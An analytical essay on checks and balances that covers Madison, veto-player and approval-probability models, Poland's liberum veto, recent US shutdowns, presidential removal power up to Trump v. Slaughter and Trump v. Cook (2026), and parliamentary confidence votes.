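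He expected the legislature to dominate a republic, so he wanted to split it into two houses elected in different ways. He doubted that an absolute veto would be enough to protect the executive, since a president might lack the nerve to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. He suggested that a link between the president and the weaker house could help, if that house came to support the president's rights without neglecting its own.

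The federal system added what Madison called a "double security". The people divide power between the federal government and the states, and each government then divides its share among separate branches, so the governments restrain one another and each restrains itself. A large country gives further protection because it contains so many interests and religious sects that an unjust majority is hard to assemble. Madison considered one alternative, a ruler independent of society who could protect the weak, but called it precarious because such a ruler might side with the oppressors or turn against everybody.

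### What three approvals are worth

A small example shows how much protection rival bodies can give. Suppose three bodies judge a proposed action separately, and each approves a good action with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.2. The chance that the action goes ahead depends on how many bodies must approve it.

| Rule | Good action goes ahead | Bad action goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
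| One body decides alone | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| All three must approve | 0.729 | 0.008 |
| Any two of the three must approve | 0.972 | 0.104 |
| Any one of the three may act | 0.999 | 0.488 |

If all three must approve, the probabilities multiply: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 is 0.729, and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 is 0.008. If any one may act, a bad action fails only when all three reject it, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.512. In general, if there are *n* bodies, each approves with probability *p*, and at least *k* must approve, the probability that the action goes ahead is

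P = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, added up for every i from k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* bodies out of *n*. The same sum applies to a cabinet, a company board or the governing body of an AI project.

Requiring any two of three bodies to agree is better than relying on a single body, since it lets through more good actions and about half as many bad ones. Requiring all three to agree is safer still, stopping another 9.6% of all bad actions, but it also stops another 24.3% of all good ones. If good and bad proposals are equally common, the stricter rule is worth having only when a bad action does more than about two and a half times as much harm as a good one does benefit. An irreversible seizure of power would easily meet that condition, but most ordinary government business would not. Letting any one of the three act alone is the most dangerous arrangement, because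 almost half of all bad actions then go ahead.

The example leaves out delay. Three bodies usually take longer to decide than one, and a good decision may be worthless if it comes late. The example also assumes that each proposal is considered only once. If the bodies judged a bad proposal afresh ten times, the chance that all three would approve it at least once would rise from 0.008 to about 0.077.

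The most important assumption is that the bodies judge independently. If the three always judge alike, the second and third approvals add nothing, and every rule gives the same probabilities as a single body, 0.90 and 0.20. If they judge alike half the time and independently the other half, a bad action goes ahead with probability 0.104 even when all three must approve, which is thirteen times the figure for independent bodies.

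### Party loyalty

Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes, two American law professors, argued in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (Harvard Law Review, 2006) that political parties have made the branches judge alike in this way. They accepted that the branches still have the legal means to resist one another, but thought that parties can weaken the motive to use them. When a member of Congress belongs to the president's party, the member's re-election often depends on the president's success. Such a member has more to gain by protecting the president than by protecting Congress.

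So the strength of the checks changes with elections even though the constitution stays the same. The branches compete much as Madison expected when different parties hold the presidency and Congress, but the competition may almost disappear when one party holds both. The framers wrote before national parties existed, although Madison helped Jefferson found one within a few years. In 1952 Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a Supreme Court opinion that party loyalties were "sometimes more binding than law" and extended a president's control into the other branches.

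Some members of Congress defend its powers only when the other party holds the presidency. The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* (2021) calls them "situational constitutionalists" and treats their behaviour as a breakdown of the separation of powers, because members ought to protect Congress whoever is president. The impeachment record mostly fits this description, though seven Republican senators voted to convict Trump in 2021.

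Party loyalty has also been much weaker at other times. In 1937 President Franklin Roosevelt, who had just been re-elected in a landslide, asked Congress to let him add up to six justices to the Supreme Court, which had been striking down his programme. Although his party held about three-quarters of the Senate, the Senate voted 70 to 20 to send the bill back to committee, and it never became law. The Democrats of that time included many southern conservatives who distrusted Roosevelt and did not need his help to win their seats. Levinson and Pildes's argument is therefore strongest when parties are united and voters judge legislators mainly by their party, as American voters have increasingly done since the 1980s.

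### One president against hundreds of legislators

Even without parties, a legislature would have trouble defending its powers. A president can change policy by executive order or other directives without asking Congress first. *Unilateral Action and Presidential Power* (Moe and Howell, 1999) compares the Constitution to an incomplete contract, an agreement that leaves many future cases open. The Constitution gives the president "the executive power" but does not define it. Presidents want to be remembered as strong leaders and have only four or eight years to earn that reputation, so they have good reason to claim the powers that the text leaves unclear.

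Legislators have less reason to resist. If a House member spends time and political capital defending Congress, all 435 members share the benefit whether they helped or not, while the member's own voters may not care. Moe and Howell described this as a prisoners' dilemma, because all members would gain from defending Congress together but each gains more by leaving the work to others. Legislators therefore tend to judge a president's order by whether their constituents like it. Members from liberal districts would support an order on civil rights, for instance, and members from conservative districts would oppose it, but few would vote on whether the president had taken over Congress's job. Madison's link between a person's interest and the rights of the office is strong for a president, who holds the office alone, but weak for a legislator, who shares Congress's powers with hundreds of others.

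Procedure makes the imbalance worse. A bill to reverse an order must pass through committees and both houses and then survive a veto, while the president needs to stop it at only one of these points. Moe and Howell reported that Congress had overridden only about 7 per cent of vetoes. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Congress often avoids passing bills that a president would successfully veto, and presidents sometimes sign bills when they expect Congress to override a veto.

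Invented numbers make their simple model of the struggle easier to follow. Every possible policy sits on a line from 0 to 100, and the law currently stands at 20. The median member of Congress wants 40 and the president wants 90. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes, and the member whose vote would decide an override wants 60. If only Congress can change the law, it passes a bill for 40, and the president signs because he prefers 40 to 20. If the president can act alone, he moves the policy to 60. Most members would prefer 40, but the deciding member wants 60 and will uphold a veto. The president cannot safely go much further, because at 70 the deciding member would prefer anything between 50 and 70, and Congress could override him with a bill just above 50.

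The power to act first therefore gets the president much, but not all, of what he wants in this model. Moe and Howell thought the model still understated his advantage because it leaves out the difficulty of getting hundreds of legislators to act together. Hamilton had acknowledged the advantage of acting first in 1793, when he defended the neutrality proclamation.

Legislators also give power away deliberately. They may agree with the president, lack his officials' expertise, or want someone else to take the blame for an unpopular choice. Each new law adds to what the president administers, and because laws often conflict, he gains discretion over how to reconcile them. Madison relied on the executive's narrow field of action to expose any overreach, which is much harder to detect when a president has millions of employees and thousands of pages of statutes to interpret.

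Moe and Howell offered a theory and left testing it to later work. They expected presidents to gain power slowly over decades rather than in a sudden takeover, choosing their moments and avoiding issues on which organized constituencies would fight back. Their theory is less helpful for a president who tries to take all power at once, since a grab that threatened every legislator personally might unite them. French deputies united against Louis-Napoléon in 1851, but only after he had soldiers in the streets.

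### Opposition parties, judges and states

A defender of Madison can reply that a rival party is as good a check as a rival institution if it controls one of the branches. New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* points to the Watergate investigation, the Senate's 1975 inquiry into illegal spying by the intelligence agencies, and the hearings on the Reagan administration's secret arms sales to Iran. In all three cases, Democrats in Congress investigated a Republican administration.

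The earlier example can show both the benefit and the drawback of this kind of check. Suppose that the president and one house always judge alike, while an opposing party controls the other house. Because that party dislikes helping the president, it approves only half of good actions and one bad action in twenty. If all three must approve, a bad action goes ahead with probability 0.01, almost as low as with three independent bodies. But a good action goes ahead with probability 0.45, half the probability under a government that one party controls.

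Opponents of the president also need to agree among themselves. *Party Divisions and Separation of Powers* (2020) notes that disagreements among House Democrats delayed the first impeachment inquiry against Trump by many months and limited the charges. The legal scholar Gregory Elinson argues that divided control has never produced a sustained defence of Congress's powers. He thinks disagreement within each party matters more than whether one party or two are in charge. The split among Trump's opponents protected him in 2019, but a split in a president's own party can strengthen the checks on him, as in 1937, when one protected the Supreme Court.

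An opposition party without a majority can still check a government if the rules give it some powers of its own. Germany's constitution, for example, obliges the Bundestag to set up a committee of inquiry whenever a quarter of its members demand one. The United States has no equivalent rule, so its minority party usually has to wait for an election.

Courts do not depend on elections in the same way, and judges have sometimes ruled against the presidents who appointed them. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Harry Truman from seizing the country's steel mills, although he or Franklin Roosevelt had appointed all nine justices. In 1974 it ordered Nixon to hand over his tapes by eight votes to none, and three of the eight justices were his own appointees. These cases support Madison's belief that permanent tenure makes judges independent of whoever appointed them. The 2024 ruling on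 presidential immunity is less encouraging, because Republican presidents had appointed all six justices in the majority and Democrats all three dissenters.

Even independent judges must wait for someone to bring a case, and a president may finish what he is doing before they decide it. They also depend on the executive to enforce their orders. Courts are therefore most useful against a president who wants to appear lawful and whose subordinates will obey a judgment.

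The states have their own officials, police forces and budgets. The Supreme Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that the federal government cannot order state officers to administer a federal programme. States also run federal elections, so a president who wants to stay in power must deal with many officials he did not appoint and cannot dismiss. In January 2021 Trump asked Georgia's chief election official, Brad Raffensperger, to "find" enough votes to reverse his defeat there. Raffensperger, a Republican who had voted for Trump, refused. His position met Madison's conditions because he owed neither his job nor his salary to the president.

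The federal government still has far more money and force than any state. State resistance usually follows party lines, and most state lawsuits against a president come from states that his opponents govern. Madison expected the two levels of government to restrain each other, and sometimes it is a state that needs restraining. In 1957 President Dwight Eisenhower sent soldiers to Little Rock, Arkansas, because the governor had used the state's National Guard to keep black students out of a white school.

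### How veto players produce deadlock

The political scientist George Tsebelis explained in *Veto Players* (2002) when checks lead to deadlock. A new policy can replace the existing one only if every veto player prefers it, so he compared systems by how many alternatives could win everyone's agreement. Fewer alternatives usually can when there are more veto players, when their preferences are further apart, or when a veto player is a group whose members are united.

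Suppose three veto players want policies at 30, 40 and 60 on a line from 0 to 100. Any policy between 30 and 60 is stuck, because every change would make at least one of them worse off. Adding a fourth veto player who wants 50 makes no difference, because the other three already block every change that player would block. A fourth who wants 80 instead would extend the upper end of the stuck range to 80. The number of vetoes alone is therefore a poor guide to how a constitution will work. If the same party controls both chambers of a legislature, the second may add hardly any obstruction or protection.

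Deadlock is useful when the existing policy is good or a proposed change would destroy people's rights, but it becomes harmful when circumstances change and the old policy stops working. Tsebelis also argued that judges and officials gain freedom when legislators cannot agree, because the legislators cannot pass a law to correct them. A president who acts by decree benefits in the same way, and in some presidential systems a long deadlock has ended in a coup. So checks meant to prevent usurpation can encourage it if they leave urgent problems unsolved.

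### Poland's liberum veto

The Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth went about as far as a state can in giving out vetoes. Its parliament, the Sejm, worked by general agreement, and from the middle of the seventeenth century any single deputy could end a session by objecting, a right known as the liberum veto. Poles regarded the laws of one session as a single whole, so the objection also cancelled everything already agreed. In 1652 a deputy named Władysław Siciński refused to let the session continue past its time limit, and the Sejm broke up without passing anything. About a third of the roughly 150 Sejms between 1573 and 1763 passed no laws. During the thirty-year reign of Augustus III, which ended in 1763, only one Sejm finished its work.

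The approval formula shows why this was likely. The lower chamber had about 170 deputies for much of this period. If each had approved a good law with probability 0.99, independently of the others, all would have agreed less than one time in five. The veto was also cheap to exploit, because a foreign government needed to bribe only one deputy. Poland's neighbours liked the arrangement, and in 1764 Russia and Prussia agreed by treaty to preserve the Polish constitution. The Sejm of 1717 had capped the army at 24,000 men, far fewer than the neighbours could field, and later attempts to enlarge it failed.

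In 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria agreed to take almost a third of the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth. They obtained the Sejm's formal consent the next year, with troops in Warsaw and generous bribes. The Sejm met as a "confederated" session, which decided by majority and in which no deputy could use the liberum veto. The veto, which had kept the Commonwealth from strengthening its army, therefore did not stop the surrender of its territory. Reformers abolished the veto in the constitution of May 1791, again through a confederated Sejm. Russia invaded the following year, and two further partitions, in 1793 and 1795, divided the rest of the country.

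The veto was one cause among several. Poland had suffered devastating wars in the seventeenth century, its elected kings were often foreigners with other interests, and its great landowners kept private armies. It also lay between three expanding powers. For generations before 1652, the Sejm had been able to seek unanimity without constant paralysis because deputies in a small minority usually gave way after a long argument, much as Swiss councillors accept a decision they opposed. The rule became ruinous when deputies lost that habit and outsiders began to pay them to object.

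### American shutdowns

A US president may spend only money that Congress has appropriated. A spending bill must normally pass the House and the Senate and be signed by the president. Because of the filibuster, most bills also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to reach a final vote there. If funding runs out before a new law passes, agencies must stop all but essential work.

Federal funding ran out on 1 October 2025. Republicans held the presidency and both houses, but they did not have 60 Senate seats, and most Democrats refused to vote for a spending bill that did not extend expiring health-insurance subsidies. The Republican measure failed fourteen times in the Senate. About 900,000 federal employees were furloughed, and about two million more worked without pay. The shutdown ended on 12 November, after 43 days, when enough Democrats accepted a promise of a later vote on the subsidies.

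Two more shutdowns followed in 2026, after federal immigration officers shot and killed two people in Minneapolis in January. One lasted four days and affected about half the departments. The other began on 14 February and closed much of the Department of Homeland Security for 76 days, while Democrats demanded limits on the officers' conduct. According to NerdWallet's *Lame-Duck Congress Faced With Averting Another Shutdown*, the law that ended it on 30 April contained none of those limits, but it also left out money for the immigration enforcement agency and the Border Patrol.

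These cases support Levinson and Pildes, because a party rather than a branch blocked the money. Pildes later noted in *The Decline of American Government* that much of the worry about polarization came from trying to fit parliamentary-style parties into a constitution with separate powers. He added that the filibuster can cause deadlock even when one party controls everything. The Constitution does not require the filibuster, so Madison's checks alone would probably not have produced the shutdown of 2025.

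The Homeland Security shutdown also showed how a president can get around a refusal of money. A 2025 law had already given the immigration agencies a large separate fund, so the shutdown affected them less than it affected airport security staff, who missed their pay and began to stay away from work. On 27 March Trump ordered the department to resume paying the airport staff, although Congress had not passed the department's budget. Withholding consent restrains an executive only if he needs that consent, and Trump already had the money from the 2025 law and claimed the authority to use another source to pay the airport staff.

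At the end of November 2026, government funding was due to expire on 11 December. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) pointed out that a lapse would be the third of the year. IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits Still in Dispute* reported that none of the twelve annual spending bills had become law. Leaders of both parties favoured another temporary extension, but some Senate Democrats wanted it to forbid spending on offensive operations against Iran unless Congress authorized them, while still paying to defend American troops and evacuate civilians. The Republican chair of the Senate's spending committee was exploring a compromise that would replace used munitions without paying for further attacks.

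The damage from a deadlock depends on what happens by default, which can be set in a constitution. Until 1980, American agencies mostly kept working when their funding lapsed. That year the attorney general concluded that the law required them to stop. Germany's constitution allows the government to keep meeting its existing obligations if a budget is late. A similar rule would spare the United States its shutdowns, but it would also weaken the only check that Congress can apply by doing nothing. If war funding continued automatically, a Congress that wanted to stop the fighting in Iran would have to pass a law and, if the president vetoed it, override the veto with a two-thirds vote in both houses.

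## Who may dismiss the officials who carry out orders

A president who acts without Congress still needs officials to carry out his orders, so his power depends partly on whether he can dismiss those who refuse. Hamilton's design requires a president who can dismiss them. If the head of an agency could ignore the president's instructions and keep the job, the president would not control that agency, and voters would be wrong to blame him for its failures. But Madison's design requires officials who can refuse, and an official whom the president can dismiss at any moment has a strong motive to obey even an improper order. For-cause protection weakens that motive, but it also protects an official who merely dislikes the president's lawful policy.

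A president can get past officials who refuse an order by replacing them, as Nixon did during the Watergate scandal. In October 1973 he ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor who was demanding the White House tapes. Richardson refused and resigned. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and left, and the next official in line, Robert Bork, dismissed Cox. Suppose that each of three officials would carry out a bad order with probability 0.2. If the president must rely on the first, the probability that the order is carried out is 0.2. If he can replace each official who refuses, it rises to 0.488, the same as when any one of three bodies could act alone. The refusals of 1973 still mattered, because the public outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, who won the tapes in court.

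### Hamilton's two essays and the debate of 1789

The US Constitution requires the Senate's consent when a president appoints senior officials, but apart from impeachment it contains no rule for dismissing them. Hamilton's essays of 1788 can be cited both for and against letting the president dismiss them alone. In *The Federalist 72* he described the people who manage the departments as the president's "assistants or deputies", whom the president should nominate and supervise. About two weeks later, in *The Federalist 77*, he wrote that the Senate's consent would be necessary "to displace as well as to appoint". He thought this would make government steadier, because a new president could not dismiss his predecessor's officials on his own.

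In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), which now governs most dismissals, the Supreme Court justices argued over both essays. The majority noted that scholars disagree over whether "displace" meant "remove" or only "replace", and that by 1793 Hamilton counted removal among the president's own powers. The dissent answered that Joseph Story and James Kent, the leading legal commentators of the next generation, read the essay as denying the president the power to remove officials without the Senate's consent. Hamilton's stated reason favours the dissent, because he promised that a change of president would not bring a general turnover of officials. A Senate that controlled only the choice of successors could do much less to prevent one.

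Congress faced this question in 1789, when it created the first departments. Some members thought the Senate must consent to a dismissal because it had consented to the appointment. Others thought Congress could choose a rule for each office. Madison led a third group, which held that the Constitution had already given the power to the president. He said that if any power was executive by nature, it was the power of "appointing, overseeing, and controlling those who execute the laws". He wanted a "chain of dependence" in which the lowest officials answered to the president and the president to the community.

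The bill for a department of foreign affairs first described its secretary as "to be removable by the President". Madison's allies worried that this wording would suggest Congress had granted the power and could take it back. They proposed instead a clause about who would keep the department's papers whenever the president removed the secretary. The House added the new clause by 30 votes to 18 and struck out the old wording by 31 to 19. In the Senate, Vice President John Adams broke a tie in favor of the president's side. Lawyers call the result the Decision of 1789, though they still disagree about what Congress decided.

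### From Myers to Seila Law

Congress first seriously challenged the president's power to dismiss officials in 1867, when it passed a law forbidding him to remove most senior ones without the Senate's consent. Andrew Johnson defied this restriction, which led to his impeachment. Congress repealed the law in 1887, but that year it also began to limit the reasons for which a president could dismiss officials. It created a railway regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission, whose members he could dismiss only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

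An older law still required the Senate's consent to dismiss a postmaster. President Woodrow Wilson dismissed Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without it, and Myers sued for his lost pay. In *Myers v. United States* (1926) the Supreme Court struck down the law. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, himself a former president, reasoned that because no president can execute the laws alone, a president must be able to choose the people who act for him and remove those for whom he can no longer be responsible.

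Nine years later the Court changed direction in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). Franklin Roosevelt wanted someone more sympathetic to his programme on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, so he dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner two years into a seven-year term. Roosevelt gave no cause. The justices ruled unanimously against him. They said that *Myers* covered only "purely executive" officials, while the FTC acted partly like a legislature, by filling in the details of a general law, and partly like a court. Congress later created dozens of agencies on the same model.

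After Watergate, Congress tried to prevent another president from dismissing the person investigating his administration. A 1978 law let a panel of judges appoint an independent counsel, whom the attorney general could dismiss only for good cause. The Court upheld the law by seven votes to one in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988). The majority accepted that prosecution is an executive task, but found that the protection did not interfere too much with the president's ability to do his job.

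Justice Antonin Scalia, the lone dissenter, argued that the Constitution gives the president all of the executive power, so a law that takes away any of it is invalid. This is the plainest form of unitary executive theory. He also objected that an ordinary prosecutor has many cases and must drop the weak ones, while an independent counsel has one target and every reason to keep looking until a crime turns up, and voters can hold nobody accountable if the investigation goes too far. Many people came to agree with him after long investigations of the Reagan and Clinton administrations had angered each party in turn, and Congress let the independent counsel law lapse in 1999.

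In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Court struck down a law that let the president remove the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, who ran the agency alone, only for cause. It left two exceptions, for multimember expert commissions without substantial executive power and for junior officers with limited duties. Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that Congress could fix the problem by giving the bureau several heads. For a time, the Court treated a protected official who ran an agency alone as more dangerous than a protected commission, because nobody inside the agency could restrain a sole director.

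### Trump v. Slaughter

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two remaining Democrats on the FTC, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He wrote that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of misconduct. Slaughter sued. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

Roberts, writing for the majority, began with the clause that vests the executive power in one president. A president needs assistants, but the power they use is his. If they could use it against his wishes, he would be like the state governors who could not act without a council, an arrangement that *The Federalist 70* had warned destroys unity. He must therefore be able to dismiss them at will. Roberts argued that this protects voters. Because officials answer to the president and he answers to the people,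 voters know whom to blame and vote out when the government performs badly.

The majority then had to show that the FTC uses executive power. The agency administers about 80 statutes. It writes rules that bind businesses, decides cases against them in its own proceedings, and sues them in court, where it obtained a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon in September 2025. The Court held that all three activities are executive, even where they resemble the work of a legislature or a judge. Roberts also doubted that independent agencies had ever been free of politics. He argued that an agency the president cannot control usually becomes more dependent on Congress, and he cited a 2001 article by Justice Elena Kagan, one of the dissenters, that made the same point.

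A weakness in Roberts's use of *The Federalist 70* is that Hamilton did not discuss the dismissal of subordinates there. When he reached that subject in *The Federalist 77*, he said the Senate would share that power. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that Hamilton can't have thought a single president must be free to dismiss officials at will.

Sotomayor's dissent relied even more on practice. She argued that Congress and presidents of both parties had created protected commissions for about 140 years, that the Constitution's silence on removal left them free to do so, and that the Court had given the president "a power unknown even to the English Crown". Abraham Lincoln had signed a law that limited his own power to dismiss the comptroller of the currency. The majority answered that Congress had abandoned that limit a year later, and that repetition does not make an invalid practice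 valid. The Court had taken the same view in 1983, when it struck down nearly 300 provisions that gave Congress a veto over executive action. Sotomayor thought the comparison failed because the 1983 rulings rested on explicit text about how Congress makes laws, and no comparable text mentions dismissal.

Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but wrote separately about the consequences. Congress had given the independent agencies broad powers to make rules and judge disputes, perhaps only because it believed that presidents could not control them. The president has now gained those powers along with the power to dismiss. Gorsuch imagined a business, out of favour with the White House, that might survive an investigation by the broadcasting regulator but then face a hostile rule from the FTC, a case before the workplace-safety agency and a prosecution for a crime newly defined by the financial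 regulator. He wrote that agencies still judge cases in-house, but now under the president's control.

Congress delegated these powers by simple majorities, but it may need two-thirds of both houses to override a veto and take them back. Gorsuch therefore wanted the courts to stop Congress from delegating so much lawmaking. His concern is close to Madison's in *The Federalist 47*. A single chain of command is safer when the office at the top has only executive power, but the modern presidency also has a good deal of delegated lawmaking power.

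The chain is also weak at the top, because voters can no longer dismiss a president in his second term. The ruling still lets him dismiss the officials below him.

The Court did not fully define executive power, and it left open the status of judges on specialist tribunals such as the Tax Court. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) adds that the opinion does not settle whether a president may directly dismiss junior officers appointed by a department head, or what happens to job protection for ordinary civil servants. According to the report, the president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of other commissions at will.

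### The exception for the central bank

On the same day, the justices kept Lisa Cook in her post on the Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Governors serve for fourteen years unless the president removes them "for cause". Trump tried to dismiss Cook in August 2025, after an official in his administration accused her of claiming two homes as her main residence on mortgage documents in 2021, before she joined the board. No president had previously tried to dismiss a governor in the bank's 111-year history.

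In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled five to four against the president. Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who had both voted for Trump in *Slaughter*, joined that case's three dissenters. Roberts held that a Federal Reserve governor must receive an explanation of the evidence and a chance to respond before the president makes a final decision. Trump's social-media post demanding that Cook resign did not meet that standard. Roberts also rejected the government's claim that any concern about a governor's conduct or competence counts as cause. The misconduct must be serious, and its connection with the governor's duties may matter. Otherwise a president could search for a past mistake whenever he wanted a more agreeable governor, and every governor would be aware of that threat when voting on interest rates.

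The majority explained the exception for the Federal Reserve mainly by history. The First Congress chartered a national bank in 1791, and private stockholders, not the president, controlled its directors. The president appointed only five of the 25 directors of its successor, founded in 1816. The founders had therefore accepted that politicians should not control the currency, because governments are tempted to sacrifice its soundness for a quick gain. The exception does not let Congress give the Federal Reserve unrelated regulatory powers.

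Justice Clarence Thomas thought the history did too little to justify the exception. The early banks were corporations that managed their own property, while the modern board is a government agency that regulates other banks. In his view, a president may dismiss its governors at will, like other executive officials. The dissenters in *Slaughter* objected from the opposite side, asking why only agencies that influence the money supply should be exempt from the rule. Both objections are strong. If the Constitution puts every executive power under the president, an old tradition of private banking hardly explains why a public regulator should be exempt. And if the real reason for the exception is that people must be able to trust that certain decisions are free of political pressure, it also applies to the commission that regulates campaign money.

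The ruling is also provisional. The Court refused the government's request to suspend a lower court's order while the lawsuit continued. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) notes that Cook may stay in office while she pursues her case. The justices did not decide whether she had done anything wrong. Roberts wrote that Trump may try again after giving her a proper hearing, and a court could then review his reasons. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Gorsuch, complained that the Court should have dealt with the request in a short order the previous autumn.

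### What "executive power" meant

Legal scholars had debated the history for decades before these rulings. Steven Calabresi and Saikrishna Prakash set out the case for a unitary executive in *The President's Power to Execute the Laws* (1994). They argued from the text that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president and names no other holder. On this reading, Congress may create offices, but the officials in them can only help the president use his own power. A law that protects an official from dismissal by the president therefore divides a power that the Constitution gives to him alone.

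In *Article II Vests the Executive Power, Not the Royal Prerogative* (2019), Julian Davis Mortenson concluded from a very large body of eighteenth-century writing that "executive power" meant the authority to carry out instructions issued by others, usually as laws, and not the full set of powers a king held. If he is right, George III's power to dismiss officials does not show that the president has the same power. But Madison argued in 1789 that a person who must carry out the laws through other people has some claim to control them. That argument needs only the narrow meaning of "executive power", so Mortenson's finding does not settle whether the president may dismiss officials.

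Jed Shugerman has disputed two other arguments for the theory. He found that the English crown could not remove the holders of many high offices, some of whom treated their posts as property. Since the king lacked a general power to remove officials, such a power was unlikely to be part of what everyone understood by executive power. In *The Indecisions of 1789* (2023), he argued that only a minority of the House shared Madison's view. The two votes on the foreign affairs bill had different majorities. Some members who voted to strike out the original wording wanted the Senate to share the power, and some who voted for the new clause thought Congress was free to grant it.

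Prakash and Aditya Bamzai defended the traditional account in *The Executive Power of Removal* (2023). They read the final statutes as endorsing the president's constitutional power, as people at the time often did. Richard Bland Lee, a congressman who had argued that the choice belonged to the legislature, wrote afterwards that his side had lost. Chief Justice John Marshall later described the power as fixed in the Constitution. But Bamzai and Prakash acknowledged that Parliament could override the crown's usual freedom to dismiss officials.

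There is good evidence that early presidents could dismiss a department head without asking the Senate. The evidence is weaker on whether Congress may limit the reasons for dismissal, which was the question in *Slaughter*. Madison said in the debate that Congress could not "diminish or modify" the power, but no motion before the House proposed a for-cause rule. Soon afterwards he said there might be strong reasons why the comptroller of the Treasury, whose work was partly like a judge's, should not serve at the president's pleasure. The majority in *Slaughter* pointed out that his proposal still let the president remove the comptroller at any time. A court hearing such a case has to decide the point, even though a historian could reasonably leave it open.

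### Checks inside the executive

Neal Katyal, a law professor, argued in *Internal Separation of Powers* (2006) that Congress had largely stopped restraining presidents, especially in foreign affairs and war, and that the executive branch should therefore contain checks of its own. He proposed giving departments overlapping duties, so that each would have reason to challenge the others, and requiring more than one agency to review important decisions. Career officials would have secure jobs so that they could give unwelcome advice. An impartial official would settle disputes between agencies, and the executive would have to report to Congress. Katyal hoped that professional pride and rivalry between departments would restrain the executive from within, as Madison had expected ambition to make the branches restrain each other.

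Defenders of the unitary executive reply that such officials answer to nobody. Voters did not choose them and cannot remove them, and if the president cannot remove them either, they face no consequences for their mistakes. Humphrey's career supports this objection. Gorsuch noted that Humphrey owed his seat on the FTC largely to party loyalty and had close ties to the timber industry, which the agency had recently investigated. Humphrey used the post to attack the agency in the newspapers, and his protection from removal mainly helped him resist the policy of a newly elected president.

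The reply is strongest against officials who block a lawful policy because they dislike it, and weaker against those who refuse to break the law, since an election does not authorize a president to break it. In principle, a for-cause removal rule can distinguish between these officials by treating disobedience to a lawful order as neglect of duty. But someone must then decide whether the order was lawful, and a court may take months to rule.

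Officials without any legal protection can also resist if they act together. In January 2021 Trump considered making Jeffrey Clark, who was willing to support his claims of election fraud, the acting attorney general. The other leaders of the Justice Department told him they would resign together, and he gave up the plan. Unlike the officials Nixon asked one after another in 1973, they made clear in advance that one willing replacement would not be enough. This check works only while a president needs many people to carry out an order. He might not need them if AI systems could do their jobs. The check also depends on lower-ranking officials being willing to resign or risk dismissal. A 2026 rule, which Gorsuch cites, removed the usual job protection from tens of thousands of additional posts.

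Congress can still make dismissals less useful to a president. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members, or more than a simple majority, before a commission may act. Commissions usually reserve some seats for the other party, so a large enough majority would need one of its votes. A president could easily defeat a supermajority rule alone by dismissing the members who voted no. After Trump dismissed the two Democrats, the FTC had only Republicans left. Requiring a minimum number of members would prevent this if empty seats counted as absent members and the president could not fill them without the Senate. He could still dismiss members, but the commission could not act again until the Senate had approved enough replacements.

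## Parliamentary government and the power to remove a leader quickly

Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, a US president can dismiss the heads of most agencies without giving a reason, but nobody can dismiss the president that way. In a parliamentary system, the legislature can dismiss the prime minister on roughly those terms. It can end the government because its members dislike the policy, distrust the prime minister or fear losing their seats at the next election, and it does not have to prove that anyone broke the law.

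### How the confidence vote works

In a parliamentary system, the majority puts ministers in office, and those ministers also lead the legislature, drafting most of its bills and setting much of its timetable. The political scientist José Antonio Cheibub explains in *Presidentialism, Parliamentarism, and Democracy* (2007) that the legislature can remove a government by passing a motion of no confidence or by rejecting a motion of confidence that the government itself has put forward. Either another government then forms from the same legislature, or the country holds an election.

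Governments propose confidence motions because they can use them as a threat. In July 1993 the British prime minister John Major lost a vote on a European treaty when some of his own Conservatives rebelled. The next day he made the same policy a question of confidence. The rebels now risked an election that their party expected to lose, and Major won by 339 votes to 299. So the power to dismiss a government also gives legislators a reason to approve what it asks for.

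Walter Bagehot gave the classic account of parliamentary government in *The English Constitution* (1867). He thought the real strength of the British system was the "close union, the nearly complete fusion" of the executive and the legislature, although books of his day still praised it for separating the powers, as Montesquieu had. The cabinet joined the two branches. It was a committee that Parliament in effect selected to run the country, but unlike an ordinary committee, it could dissolve Parliament and ask the voters for a new one.

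Bagehot compared this with the United States, which had just come through a civil war. Congress could refuse a president the laws and taxes he needed and still leave him to answer for the results. A British cabinet refused these would resign, so whoever was in office had the means to govern. He also complained that the American system had "no elastic element", because if a crisis called for a different kind of leader, Americans had to wait for the next scheduled election. Britain had changed leaders in the middle of the Crimean War. On 29 January 1855 the House of Commons voted by 305 to 148 to investigate the condition of the army. Lord Aberdeen resigned the next day, and within about a week Lord Palmerston, a much more warlike politician, had replaced him. Bagehot admitted that Abraham Lincoln had turned out well, but he put this down to luck and wrote that "success in a lottery is no argument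 for lotteries".

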